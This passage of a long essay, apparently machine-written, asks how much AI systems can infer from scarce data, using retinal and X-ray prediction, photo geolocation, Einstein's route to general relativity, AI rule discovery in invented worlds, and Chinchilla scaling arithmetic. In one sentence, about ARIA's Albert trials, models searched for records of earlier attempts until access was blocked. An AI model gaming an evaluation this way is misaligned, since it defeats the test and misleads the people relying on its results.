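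The estimates of sex and age were unusually successful. The others look much less impressive when their errors are compared with those from guessing the average every time.

| Quantity | Average error of the networks | Average error when guessing the mean |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 3.26 years | 7.06 years |
| Systolic blood pressure | 11.35 mmHg | 14.57 mmHg |
| Body mass index | 3.29 | 3.62 |
| HbA1c, a measure of blood sugar | 1.39 points | 1.67 points |

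Three years later, Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues pointed out in *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans* (2020) that nobody had yet replicated the result for sex. Others soon did, with lower scores. Korot, Pontikos and colleagues reached an AUC of 0.93 in *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning* (2021), with a network that doctors built without writing code. It was right 86.5% of the time on photographs from the collection it had learned from, and 78.6% of the time on those from another hospital. Munk, Kurmann and colleagues reached an AUC of only 0.80 in *Assessment of patient specific information in the wild on fundus photography* (2021), using 135,667 photographs from a varied group of patients, although three-dimensional scans of the retina raised this to 0.90.

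The difference between the sexes is therefore real, but how much a network can extract depends on the patients and the equipment. If men and women are about equally common, an accuracy of 86.5% amounts to at least 0.43 bits of information about sex, and 78.6% to at least 0.25 bits. The network thus extracted perhaps half of the one bit needed to specify a patient's sex from a picture file of millions of binary digits.

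Researchers can describe only part of what the networks may be using. When Poplin and colleagues mapped which areas mattered for predicting sex, the maps mainly highlighted the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye. *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters* reports that measurements of blood vessels, disc shape and colour were enough for an AUC of 0.78 in young adults. Women tended to have a more oval disc, for example. Those features leave a good deal of the networks' performance unexplained, and *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking* describes the features behind it as elusive.

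In a more troubling example, Gichoya and colleagues (2022) found in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* that neural networks could identify patients' self-reported race from X-rays, with an AUC of 0.91 to 0.99 on X-rays from outside the training data. Radiologists know of no way to do this by eye. The obvious explanations predicted race poorly, with an AUC of 0.55 for body mass index alone and 0.61 for the pattern of diseases. The networks could still identify race after filtering had made the images unrecognisable to people.

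Part of that signal may come from how clinics take the X-rays. Lotter (2024), in *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays*, showed that technical settings affect the networks' predictions. If clinics use different settings for different groups of patients, a network can learn to recognise a group from the settings rather than from anatomy.

### Where was this photograph taken?

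Locating photographs shows more clearly how much a system depends on what it has seen before. In *PIGEON*, Haas, Skreta and colleagues (2023) trained a network to work out where street-level pictures were taken. It named the right country 92% of the time and placed over 40% of its guesses within 25 km of the true location. A circle of that radius covers about one part in 76,000 of the Earth's land, so if every place was equally likely beforehand, a guess this close supplies about 16 bits about the location.

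The network learned from 400,000 street images, and it was built on an earlier one that had learned from 400 million captioned pictures. Details in a new photograph, such as the paint on a road or the shape of a bollard, are useful only because the network has learned where in the world they occur. The 2025 trials of OpenAI's o3 are consistent with this, since the model did better on places that tourists often photograph.

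### Small inputs and long experience

In most of these cases, then, a system inferred a lot from one small input because it had already learned from an enormous number of others. Poplin and colleagues' retinal networks are the clearest example. They learned which features are more common in men by training on nearly 1.8 million labelled photographs, and then gained less than one bit about sex from each new one. Nobody could work out those features from a single unlabelled retina, however intelligently they reasoned.

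The elliptic-curve seeds would be an exception for an ideal reasoner, since a few hundred bits were enough to reveal the program. The program is short, and together the published seeds contain more bits than it takes to describe the generator, the start times and the candidates' positions. An ideal reasoner who had never heard of C could find it by trying every short program, but no real machine could search even the roughly 10⁹⁰ programs that are 300 bits long. Claude could start with 34 combinations because it had learned from earlier text which generators programmers used in the 1990s, so its search took half an hour.

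This supports one part of Yudkowsky's view. Experts had examined these seeds and retinas for years without noticing the information in them, so human performance is a poor guide to how much information data contain. A superintelligence with broad knowledge might find a great deal in existing archives without new observations. But the same cases count against the idea that it could do so from three frames and nothing else, because the systems that succeeded had either a vast number of relevant examples or a good account of how the data were produced.

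### Patterns that belong to the dataset

A model that learns from a large dataset also learns its incidental correlations. Hill, Koback and Schilling (2024), in *The risk of shortcutting in deep learning algorithms for medical imaging research*, trained networks to predict from knee X-rays whether patients avoided beer or refried beans. The networks reached an AUC of 0.73 for beer and 0.63 for beans. The X-rays contain traces of the clinic and the machine, which correlate with where patients live, who they are and what they consume, so a network can predict diet without any sign of it in the knee itself.

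Such an accident can make a medical test look much better than it is. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs*, combined X-rays from two hospital systems. About 34% of the X-rays from one system showed pneumonia, against about 1% from the other, and a network could identify which system an X-ray came from almost perfectly. Ranking patients by hospital system alone would have given an AUC of about 0.86 on the combined X-rays. The network trained on the combined data did clearly worse at a third hospital system, where this shortcut didn't help.

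People can also mistake a real pattern for a different one. Poplin and colleagues used photographs of the retina to predict heart attacks and other major cardiac events within five years, with an AUC of 0.70. Age alone gave 0.66, and their networks could estimate age from the photographs. The test patients had only 150 such events, so the margin of error around 0.70 ran from about 0.65 to 0.74. The photographs may therefore have added little beyond the patients' age.

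Gerrits, Elen and colleagues (2020) investigated this problem in *Age and sex affect deep learning prediction of cardiometabolic risk factors*, using retinal photographs from 3,000 people in Qatar. Their networks appeared to estimate testosterone because they were recognising sex. Men have far more testosterone than women on average, so a network that recognises sex can score well on a mixed group even if it can't tell which of two men has more.

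## Can an AI reach a new physical theory from scarce evidence?

Claude already knew what kind of program generated the elliptic-curve seeds, but someone looking for a new law of physics has to invent the explanation for the data. General relativity is the usual test case, because Einstein found it when almost every measurement still agreed with Newton. Some people cite it to show how much a good mind can work out from little data, and others to show that no analysis of data would have produced the theory.

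### What Einstein had to work with

A body's gravitational mass determines how strongly gravity pulls on it, and its inertial mass determines how hard it is to accelerate. Newton's theory gives no reason for the two to be equal, but they are, which is why all bodies fall at the same rate. *LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026) reports that Newton confirmed the equality to one part in a thousand, Laplace to one in ten million, and the Hungarian physicist Loránd Eötvös to one in a billion.

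If the ratio of the two masses could have been anything from 0 to 2, finding it within a billionth of 1 gives about 30 bits of evidence for a theory that requires them to be equal. But anyone could add that requirement to Newton's theory and get the same 30 bits. General relativity has the advantage of explaining the equality without the extra assumption.

Einstein's special relativity, from 1905, was another clue. *Einstein's Speed* describes the reasoning that nobody in a closed room should be able to tell how fast the room is moving, so absolute speed has no place in physics. In special relativity no influence travels faster than light, whereas Newton's gravity acts instantly across any distance. Comparing the two theories was therefore enough to show that they contradicted each other, without any measurement.

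The one known failure of Newton's theory was Mercury. The point where the planet comes closest to the Sun moves round by 43 arcseconds a century more than the theory predicts. That is about a tenth of an arcsecond per orbit, or one part in 12 million of a full circle. The French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier reported the discrepancy in 1859, and astronomers blamed an undiscovered planet, which they named Vulcan. General relativity gives

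extra advance per orbit = 6πGM / (c²a(1 − e²))

where M is the Sun's mass, and a and e describe the size and shape of Mercury's orbit. This comes to 0.1035 arcseconds, or 43 over the 415 orbits in a century. Science 2.0's *AI Cannot "Solve" Quantum Gravity Or All Of Physics* (2026) stresses that Einstein had nothing to adjust in order to get this number.

With a suitable mass and orbit, the hypothetical planet Vulcan could have produced almost any value for the unexplained precession of Mercury's orbit. Suppose that the Vulcan theory made every value from 0 to 100 arcseconds per century equally likely, and that astronomers could measure the precession to within one arcsecond per century. The measurement would then provide less than six bits of evidence for general relativity over Vulcan.

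Einstein also pursued a wrong theory for a time. In 1907 he realised that a person in free fall feels no gravity, and that acceleration can imitate it. By 1912 he was working with the mathematician Marcel Grossmann on equations that treated gravity as curvature. According to Zahavy, they found equations very close to the right ones but rejected them, wrongly concluding that these didn't reduce to Newton's law where gravity is weak and unchanging. In 1913 they published a different theory. Einstein defended it for two years and even tried to prove that it was the only one possible.

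He gave it up in 1915, when he knew that it failed for Mercury and for rotating systems. He went back to the earlier approach, calculated Mercury's orbit correctly on 18 November and presented the final equations a week later:

R_ik − ½ g_ik R = −κ T_ik

The left side describes the curvature of space and time, and the right side describes the matter and energy that cause it. No new measurement had prompted the change.

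### Did he already have enough evidence?

In *Einstein's Arrogance* (2007), Yudkowsky argues that Einstein must have had enough evidence to single out the equations of general relativity when he first thought of them, or he couldn't have got them right. Even a hunch would have needed that evidence, because a hunch is also a brain process that works on information. Nobody can find one target in a million with only 19 bits of evidence, whether they reason consciously or not. Yudkowsky adds that it would be an odd coincidence if Einstein had just enough evidence to think of the theory and no more, so he thinks Einstein's confidence was probably justified before anyone tested a new prediction.

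The principle is sound, but it only limits how often guesses succeed, so a single guess can still be right. Nineteen bits of evidence raise the probability of a one-in-a-million hypothesis to about a third. Thirteen bits raise it to only 0.8%. But if a hundred physicists each pursued a different candidate with a 0.8% chance of being right, there would be about an 80% chance that one of them was right, and we would remember the one who succeeded.

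Einstein had competitors, including the Finnish physicist Gunnar Nordström, whose theory of gravity was also consistent with special relativity. The physics blog Of Particular Significance uses Nordström's theory as an example of one that was mathematically sound but wrong. In his theory, the Sun doesn't bend starlight. General relativity predicts a bend of 1.75 arcseconds at the Sun's edge, twice the Newtonian estimate, and astronomers confirmed this prediction during the 1919 eclipse.

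Einstein's mistake of 1913 weakens Yudkowsky's conclusion about confidence, since Einstein was also confident in that theory, and it was wrong. But the mistake supports Yudkowsky's more important point. Einstein had essentially the same observations in 1913 as in 1915 and was delayed by faulty mathematics, so an ideal reasoner would not have lost those two years.

Einstein had few anomalies to guide him toward general relativity, but he had plenty of evidence, most of it from the successes of older physics. By requiring his equations to reproduce Newton's law for weak gravity, he used two centuries of astronomy to constrain them with a single condition.

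The prior affects how strongly all this favoured general relativity. *The Coherence Principle* (2026) proposes a prior that favours theories consistent with the established principles of their time, and applies it to general relativity. The principles of 1900 included absolute time, flat space and instantaneous gravity. A prior based on them would have counted strongly against general relativity, but one based on the physics of 1915 would have favoured it. A reasoner that kept the principles of 1900 after special relativity would have needed far more evidence to reach the same theory.

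### Is there a step that machines can't take?

Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, draws a very different conclusion from the same history. He uses the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce's division of reasoning into deduction (applying a rule to a case), induction (inferring a rule from many cases) and abduction (inventing an explanation for a surprising result). He argues that induction couldn't have produced general relativity because Newton's theory made almost no errors. A system that learns by reducing its errors would have had nothing to push it towards a new theory of space and time, and would more likely have added the hypothetical planet Vulcan. Deduction couldn't have produced it either, because deduction starts from assumptions and the necessary ones were missing.

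Zahavy illustrates abduction with Einstein, who imagined what a physicist would feel in a lift accelerating through empty space and recognised the sensation as gravity. Zahavy considers language models structurally incapable of this jump because they handle words without such experience. He accepts that a model could plausibly derive the rest of the theory if given Einstein's assumptions. To get the assumptions themselves, he suggests simulated worlds in which an AI can act, for example by cutting the cable of a lift to see what happens.

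Zahavy is probably right about Vulcan if Mercury's orbit is the only evidence, since six bits are too few to justify much new mathematics. But a contradiction between two successful theories is also an error, and a reasoner can find it without new data. Zahavy thinks an AI could detect such contradictions in the scientific literature, much as it finds bugs in a program.

Einstein's imagined lift added no observations. What happens in it follows from what he already knew about falling and acceleration, and the evidence behind the idea was the old finding that all bodies fall alike. Picturing the lift helped Einstein, a bounded reasoner, notice what that finding implied. A machine might notice it another way, because the finding has been in print for centuries. Zahavy's account of how Einstein found general relativity is reasonable, but it doesn't show that a new theory can only be found that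 way.

### What networks have learned from orbits

Machines have rediscovered Newton's law of gravity from records of the planets. Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues (2022), in *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning*, used the positions of the Sun, the planets and the larger moons, 31 bodies in all, at half-hour intervals over 30 years. They trained a neural network to predict the bodies' accelerations, with one adjustable number for each body that played the part of its mass. They then ran a symbolic regression, a search for a short formula that does the same as the network. Out of more than a hundred million candidates, the best was

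F = G M₁M₂ / r²

directed along the line between the two bodies. The network's masses were wrong by 9.1% on average. After Lemos and colleagues put the formula in the network's place and fitted the masses again, the error fell to 1.6%. The formula also predicted the orbits better than the network it came from.

The evidence was plentiful, since 30 years of half-hourly readings amount to over 500,000 snapshots. NASA's service also calculates those positions from a physical model fitted to observations, so it had already used the theory of gravity to help clean the data. Lemos and colleagues built in Newton's second and third laws and the assumption that physics is the same in every place and direction. They say the method wouldn't have worked without such assumptions.

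In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues left those assumptions out. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on ten million simulated solar systems, 20 billion tokens in total, to predict each planet's next position. Its predictions had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect. They then trained it further on examples of the force on a planet, to test whether it would generalize to new cases as Newton's law does.

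Symbolic regression on the network's answers produced a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none resembled Newton's law. In one formula, the force depended on the cosine of the cosine of a mass. A much simpler method that received the true masses, positions and velocities led to the right law all five times.

Part of the explanation is that the original task didn't require forces. Vafa and colleagues left out the planets' pull on one another, so each planet followed a perfect ellipse. Kepler's rules for ellipses predict such orbits as well as Newton's law does, so no amount of this data could favour one over the other. A planet's own mass also has almost no effect on its path, although the force on it depends on that mass. Vafa and colleagues allowed for this by showing the network two true forces from every test orbit and repeating the experiment with pairs of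 bodies of similar mass. The network still produced a nonsensical law.

*From Kepler to Newton*, a reply by Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), shows how much the result depended on the network's inductive bias. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 symbols, so the network had to learn which symbols stood for neighbouring places. It learned this only roughly, and working out an inverse-square law requires reliable distances. Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates and added noise during training to stop small errors from building up.

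When Liu and colleagues gave their network a long stretch of past positions, it fitted ellipses, as Kepler had. When they gave it only the last few positions, it computed forces, as Newton had. Newton's laws can give the next position from just the present and previous ones, so the shorter input matched those laws. But Liu and colleagues knew which law they hoped to find, whereas someone looking for an unknown law would have to guess which restriction to impose.

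Vafa and colleagues also gave three general-purpose models a small version of the task. OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each saw 450 positions of a planet and ten values of the force, without being told that the values were forces, and had to predict the remaining values. Most of their predictions were poor. All three models date from 2025 and are well behind today's, so the results are weak evidence of how current systems would do.

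### The Einstein test

In February 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a test at an AI summit in New Delhi. The test is to train an AI on all human knowledge up to 1911 and see whether it discovers general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915 (El País, *El test de Einstein*, 2026). Hassabis expects a system to pass within a decade.

The cut-off year affects what Hassabis's test measures. Einstein had the idea in 1907 that acceleration imitates gravity, so a system with a 1911 cut-off could read about it. Zahavy says language models can't make the jump to that idea, but a system could pass the test without making it. A cut-off before 1907 would test the jump, but one before 1905 would also remove special relativity.

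A fair examination needs other safeguards too. The AI's makers shouldn't know beforehand which discovery the examiners will choose, or they could prepare the system for it. The system should be able to request the result of any experiment that was possible at the time. The examiners also have to explain the problem without giving away the answer, which is hard for people who know it. A question that points the system to one idea out of a thousand gives it about ten bits of information.

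So far only small models have learned exclusively from old text. In *Machina Mirabilis*, Hla trained a model with 3.3 billion parameters on pre-1900 text. Talkie has 13 billion parameters and learned from pre-1931 text, which is too late for this purpose because general relativity was already well known. Popular Science's *This AI thinks it's the 1800s* describes a hobby project that used 90 gigabytes of London texts from 1800 to 1875 and doesn't always write coherently.

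If a model trained only on old text fails to find the new theory, the most likely reason is that it is too weak. A model of the same size trained on modern text would also be a poor research physicist, so the failure wouldn't show whether the old evidence was sufficient. Success would be hard to interpret because later physics could have leaked into the training data. Old books come with later prefaces and footnotes, scanned files often have the wrong date, and a single stray page on curved space could be enough to give the model the key idea.

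Hiding the names from a modern model doesn't solve the problem. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) reports a test in which a 20-billion-parameter model had to pick which of two theories was a true reinterpretation of the evidence. The researchers made up two of the five cases, and another compared relativity with the older ether theory.

| Version of the cases | Correct answers |
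|---|---|
| With names | 87% |
| Without names, but with figures for how well each theory fitted | 48% |
| Without names or figures | 53% |

Guessing would give 50%, so the model was relying on the names. The exception was relativity, which the model got right every time, even without names, because the expression (1 − v²)^(−1/2) is recognisable whatever letters are used. General relativity is at least as famous, so the Einstein test is hardly valid for a model that has read about it.

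### Laws that nobody has written about

Examiners can avoid leaks by inventing the physics. The British research funding agency ARIA tested a system called Albert this way. In Albert, several copies of a language model act as a research team. One copy proposes hypotheses, another chooses which to test, and a third runs the experiments with simulated instruments. ARIA's *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026) reports how Albert did in five invented worlds, each with about five hidden rules that differ completely from those on Earth. Albert had up to 24 hours in each world.

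Albert found all five rules of the chemistry world with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, but only two with Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash. In a world about cause and effect, it found every rule with Gemini and all but one with GPT-5.5. In the physics, ecology and genetics worlds, it found at most three of the five rules with either model. Scores had risen sharply over the previous six months, and OpenAI and Google have both released stronger models since.

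This is good evidence that language models can discover rules they have never read about, which some critics had doubted. But the scoring was generous. ARIA counted only the best of three attempts in each world and didn't penalize wrong rules, so a system that proposed many rules was more likely to include the right ones. In early trials, the models also looked for records of previous attempts, until ARIA blocked access to them.

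Albert could run new experiments throughout, so it never had to work from scarce evidence. Finding five rules in a world designed to have about five is also easier than realising that an accepted idea, such as absolute time, is wrong.

### Proofs and physical theories

In *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?*, Shalyt, Regev and colleagues (2026) sort discoveries in physics into new solutions, new equations, and new frameworks or principles. AI has produced many new solutions and some new equations. As of July 2026, Shalyt and colleagues knew of no AI that had produced a successful new principle or mathematical framework.

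They don't blame a lack of creativity, because AI systems have already surprised mathematicians. An OpenAI model combined techniques from two fields to disprove a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Anthropic's Fable found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which concerns when certain systems of polynomials can be reversed. Even experts found the construction obscure at first, but they later worked out a geometrical explanation.

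After these proofs, it is hard to argue that AI can only rearrange familiar ideas. Shalyt and colleagues think it lacks the judgement to tell which of many new ideas are worth years of work. Great physicists seldom write down how they do this, so a model has little to learn from. The proofs don't settle whether AI has this judgement, because people had already chosen the problems and knew what would count as an answer.

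Mathematics needs no new observations, since anyone can check a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture by calculation. A physical theory can pass every mathematical check and still be false, as Nordström's theory of gravity was. AI's success in mathematics is therefore good evidence that it could work out the consequences of a new theory, and some evidence that it could think of one, but not evidence of whether the theory would be true.

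Harvard Gazette's *Can a chatbot be a co-author?* (February 2026) reported that GPT-5.2 Pro had proposed a formula about gluons, the particles that carry the strong nuclear force, and that an internal OpenAI model had proved it in 12 hours. Four physicists had been unable to solve the problem. The formula follows from the existing theory of gluons, so the proof was enough to establish it.

Researchers at Yale and elsewhere re-examined 250 answers that AI models had supposedly got wrong in physics tests, and found only 12 real physics errors. The rest were due to faulty questions or marking. John Sous of Yale says in The News International's *Is AI ready to rewrite our understanding of physics?* that AI will do extremely well on any well-defined problem, however hard, but that it isn't yet clear whether it can carry out research from start to finish.

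The most ambitious attempt so far is a theory of quantum gravity, which physicists have sought for decades to reconcile general relativity with quantum mechanics. The physicist Venkatesa Chandrasekaran published an 83-page proposal on 25 November 2026, after using some 400 million tokens in his work with GPT-6 Astra. According to IO+'s *Three major breakthroughs that AI helped make possible* (2026), the theory covers only empty space, gives finite answers where earlier calculations gave infinite ones, and reproduces both Einstein's equations at low energies and the standard formula for the entropy of a black hole. OpenAI supplied the computing power, and its head, Sam Altman, praised the perseverance behind the proposal. The physicist Jonathan Oppenheim pointed out problems that the AI had caused, and the mathematical physicist Peter Woit called the proposal a publicity stunt.

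This proposal recovers Einstein's equations, just as general relativity recovered Newton's law, so it is supported by a century of successful tests. But any serious rival must recover the same equations, so those tests don't favour this proposal over the others, and nobody has measured the entropy of a black hole. Physicists already have string theory and loop quantum gravity, and no experiment favours either. Einstein could check his equations against a discrepancy in Mercury's orbit that had been known for 56 years, but physicists have no comparable measurement for testing a theory of quantum gravity.

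## How much data do AI systems need compared with people?

Everything Einstein had read and heard by 1915 would make up a tiny fraction of the text that goes into training a language model. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *The data black hole at the center of AI*, estimated the size of the difference in June 2026. He assumes that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour. With 16 waking hours a day for 18 years, that makes

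2,000 × 16 × 365 × 18 ≈ 210 million words

Leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, which are words or parts of words. Ten trillion tokens is about 50,000 times the person's total, and 200 trillion is about a million times, so Dwarkesh's "close to a million fold" is near the top of his own range.

His other example is driving. A teenager needs about 20 hours of practice, and Dwarkesh says that self-driving cars have needed 1,000 to 10,000 times more data, even if we count the teenager's first 16 years of life. Those years contain about 93,000 waking hours. Tesla's customers have driven about 10 billion miles with its supervised system, or about 330 million hours at 30 miles an hour. That is 3,600 times the teenager's waking life and nearly 17 million times the 20 hours of practice. Waymo's cars have driven about 200 million miles by themselves, which at the same speed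 is only 70 times the teenager's waking life, though Waymo also trains on simulated driving.

These ratios don't quite measure sample efficiency, which is how little data a learner needs to reach a given level of performance, because the person and the model reach different levels. A leading model can discuss law and medicine in dozens of languages, which nobody learns to do from 210 million words, and it is much better than people at guessing the next word of a text.

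### Could a larger model make up the difference?

The human brain has about 100 trillion synapses, the connections between nerve cells. Dwarkesh estimates that leading models have roughly 5 trillion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Larger models learn more from each token, so people might need less data simply because their brains are bigger than the models.

Dwarkesh's reply relies on a formula from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), the paper that introduced a model called Chinchilla. Its researchers trained over 400 language models and fitted their results with

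loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

The loss is the model's average surprise at the next token, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss a perfect predictor would still have, the second term is the penalty for limited model size, and the third is the penalty for limited data. Because the terms are separate, making the model infinitely large would remove only the second.

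We can work out how much data that would save.

1. Training takes about 6ND arithmetic operations, so a fixed computing budget fixes N × D.
2. If the budget is split in the best way, shifting a little of it from data to size leaves the loss unchanged. This requires α times the size penalty to equal β times the data penalty.
3. The two penalties together are therefore 1 + β/α times the data penalty.
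4. An infinitely large model has no size penalty, so its data penalty can be that much larger for the same loss. It needs fewer tokens by a factor of

(1 + β/α)^(1/β)

In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues reconstructed 240 of the original data points from a graph and found that the first fit had stopped too early. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) refitted the data with a different method.

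| Source of the constants | α | β | Saving in data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original paper | 0.339 | 0.285 | 8.5 times |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 0.348 | 0.366 | 7.1 times |
| *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* | 0.351 | 0.459 | 6.2 times |

So Dwarkesh's figure of about 10 is slightly high. Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters and learned from 1.4 trillion tokens. Besiroglu and colleagues' constants imply that an infinitely large model would match its loss after about 190 billion tokens, which is still 900 times what a person hears and reads by adulthood.

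But the calculation assumes the best split between size and data, and companies now often train small models on far more text than that, because small models are cheaper to run. For a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 16 trillion tokens, the size penalty is nearly six times the data penalty, so an infinitely large model could match it with about 175 times less data, or 91 billion tokens. Dwarkesh's factor of 10 is far too low for such a model, but his conclusion still holds, because 91 billion tokens is over 400 times the person's total.

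The formula is also less reliable than these figures suggest. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the formula predicts the loss of larger training runs poorly, and that its predictions get worse as the runs get larger. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, took four published sets of results and looked for other constants that fitted at least as well as the standard ones. At 300 times the largest amount of computing power in the data, these fits gave estimates of the computing power needed for a given loss that differed by a factor of 14 to 146. Extrapolating to an infinite model goes much further beyond the data. Some researchers also raise the sum of the two penalties to a further power. This doesn't affect the derivation, since the same combinations of N and D still give equal losses, but it may change the fitted values of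 α and β.

More importantly, the formula describes only one way of training. Dwarkesh infers that people are on a different scaling curve, and the formula doesn't rule out that a machine could be on a different one too.

### Training on as much text as a person gets

AI companies have had little reason to use text sparingly because there was always more of it, but that is changing. According to *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025), the computing power used for training grows fourfold a year, while the text on the web grows by 3%. Kim, Kotha and colleagues asked how well a model could do with as much computing power as it could use but only 200 million tokens, which happens to be almost exactly Dwarkesh's figure for a person.

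When Kim and colleagues repeated the text too many times or made the model too large, the model began to memorise the text and got worse at predicting new text. A model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million, although the Chinchilla formula implies that a larger model trained on the same data always does better. They solved this by strengthening weight decay, a penalty that pulls parameters towards zero, to as much as 30 times its usual value, after which larger models again did better than smaller ones.

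Averaging the predictions of several separately trained models helped even more. Together, three 300-million-parameter models beat the estimated limit for a single model of any size. With both methods taken to their estimated limits, Kim and colleagues could match the best result of standard training with 5.17 times less data. A single 300-million-parameter model that learned from a group of eight kept 83% of the group's advantage, so most of the gain doesn't require a huge system in everyday use. In a separate test, they gave models already trained on language further training in mathematics. Their method did better with 4 billion tokens than ordinary training did with 73 billion, which they reported as a 17.5-fold saving in data.

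Q Labs' *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026) reports that a group of models with 18 billion parameters in total learned as much from 100 million tokens as a standard model would from a billion, a tenfold gain in data efficiency. The group had 180 parameters per token, whereas Chinchilla had 20 tokens per parameter. A later combination of techniques raised the gain to about 12.9-fold under the same conditions. One of these techniques, chain distillation, trains each model partly to imitate the one before it. It made no meaningful difference in the first tests for *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* (2026), so some of that gain may not carry over to other set-ups.

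Computation can replace data in other ways. *How to Loop Your Transformer* (2026) describes models that pass each token through the same layers twice. They needed so much less text to reach a given loss that training took less computation overall, even though each token took more. Artificial data can also help. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) reports that models with only 50 or 100 million tokens of real language did better if they were first trained on nested brackets or the output of cellular automata, neither of which contains words.

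*Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (2026) uses no natural data in training. It argues that ordinary text teaches a model both general regularities, which a computer could generate for itself, and contingent facts, such as the name of Mongolia's capital, which it couldn't. So far the experiments have used only models with fewer than 25 million parameters.

Savings of 5 to 20 times are large for a couple of years' work, but small compared with a ratio of 50,000 or more. The comparison at 200 million tokens is fairer than Dwarkesh's ratio because the model and the person get the same amount of text. Kim and colleagues tested their models on simple science questions and everyday physical reasoning, while a person who has heard or read the same number of words can usually hold a long conversation, follow an argument and learn a trade.

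### A network that learns from one puzzle

The ARC-AGI-1 puzzles test learning from very few examples. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and a hidden rule turns the first grid in each pair into the second. The solver has to apply that rule to a new grid. *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining* (Liao and Gu, 2025) describes CompressARC, a system that starts afresh on each puzzle and learns only from that puzzle. It has 76,000 parameters and solved 20% of the evaluation puzzles, with two guesses allowed for each. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a technical report on the competition, reports that CompressARC took about 20 minutes per puzzle on one consumer graphics card.

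CompressARC is a practical relative of Solomonoff induction. Ideally, one would find the shortest program that prints the whole puzzle, including the missing grid, and trust its answer. Instead of searching through programs, Liao and Gu use a neural network that turns a random-looking input into grids. Training adjusts the network and its input to minimise

bits to specify the input + bits to correct the known grids

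The missing grid needs no corrections, so the network fills it in with whatever its compact description of the other grids implies.

In one puzzle, lines divide the grid into boxes, and a box's colour depends on which side of the grid it is on. After 50 training steps the network had copied the lines, and after 350 it was putting the right colours in the side boxes. By the end, the input contained little except the positions of the lines and a table matching colours to directions, which is much how a person might describe the rule.

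| System | What it learned from | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| U-Net, a standard image network | The puzzle itself | 0.75% |
| CompressARC | The puzzle itself | 20% |
| HRM, a network trained only on ARC | ARC training and test puzzles | 40.3% |
| OpenAI's o3 | Internet-scale data | 87.5% |

The o3 result comes from a different set of puzzles, so it isn't strictly comparable. The first two rows are the most informative because both systems learned from the same data. CompressARC did over 25 times better because of its inductive bias. Liao and Gu designed the network by hand so that rotating a puzzle or swapping its colours makes no difference by default. They also used the separate training puzzles, which CompressARC itself wasn't trained on, to help them choose its other built-in operations. CompressARC fails when the built-in operations don't suit a puzzle's rule. For example, it can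 continue a pattern over a short distance but not a long one.

### What people bring to the task

A common objection to Dwarkesh's comparison is that evolution was humanity's training and childhood is only the final adjustment. He replies that the genome is far too small to store a trained brain. He gives its size as 3 gigabytes, but its 3 billion letters, at two bits each, take up only 750 megabytes, which strengthens his point. Storing even one bit for each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses would take 12.5 terabytes, about 17,000 times as much. A person must therefore acquire most of the details of those connections during life.

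However, the genome could make learning faster without storing the details, by specifying a learning rule, the layout of the brain and the drives that direct a child's attention. Six billion bits is plenty for that, and CompressARC shows how much a good design can achieve with the same data. Dwarkesh accepts that evolution may have found the right settings and goals for learning. So his reply refutes the idea that evolution did the training, but evolution may still have supplied much of the prior.

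Experience adds to that prior. In a 2018 experiment, people finished a simple platform game in under two minutes. When researchers disguised the game's objects, including ladders, monsters and keys, people took over 20 minutes. They had learned the original version quickly mostly because of knowledge they brought to the game.

Another objection is that counting words leaves out what children see, hear and touch. Each eye sends the brain roughly 10 million bits a second, which adds up to about 2 × 10¹⁵ bits by the age of 12. A training set of 40 trillion tokens, at around four bits per token, contains 1.6 × 10¹⁴ bits. By this measure, the child has received over ten times as much data as the model.

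Dwarkesh answers that people born blind or deaf are just as intelligent as everyone else. This is strong evidence that most of those visual bits aren't necessary, as you'd expect given how alike successive moments of vision are. It doesn't show that words alone would be enough, because a blind child still handles objects, moves around and hears people talk about what is happening nearby, and a text-only model does none of this. Dwarkesh adds that deaf people take in far fewer than 200 million words, but this is doubtful for those who grow up with sign language, which is a full language.

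AI systems can also learn quickly once they have been trained. A language model can often use an unfamiliar notation after one example in its prompt, or new software after reading the manual, without any change to its parameters. If we count only the teenager's 20 hours towards learning to drive, we should count only the one example towards learning the notation. The gap between AI systems and people nearly disappears when measured this way.

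AI systems still need more data than people to learn some skills. Dwarkesh points out that AI companies pay hundreds of experts to produce examples for each kind of office work, and that a model may make hundreds or thousands of attempts at a training problem that a student would try once or twice. Julian Togelius of New York University and his colleagues found that people also learn unfamiliar video games much faster than AI systems do. In an April 2026 Popular Science article, *Humans can still beat AI at video games*, they describe the result of giving a language model a game it has never seen as "almost certain failure". Several stronger models have come out since.

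### How far both are from the ideal

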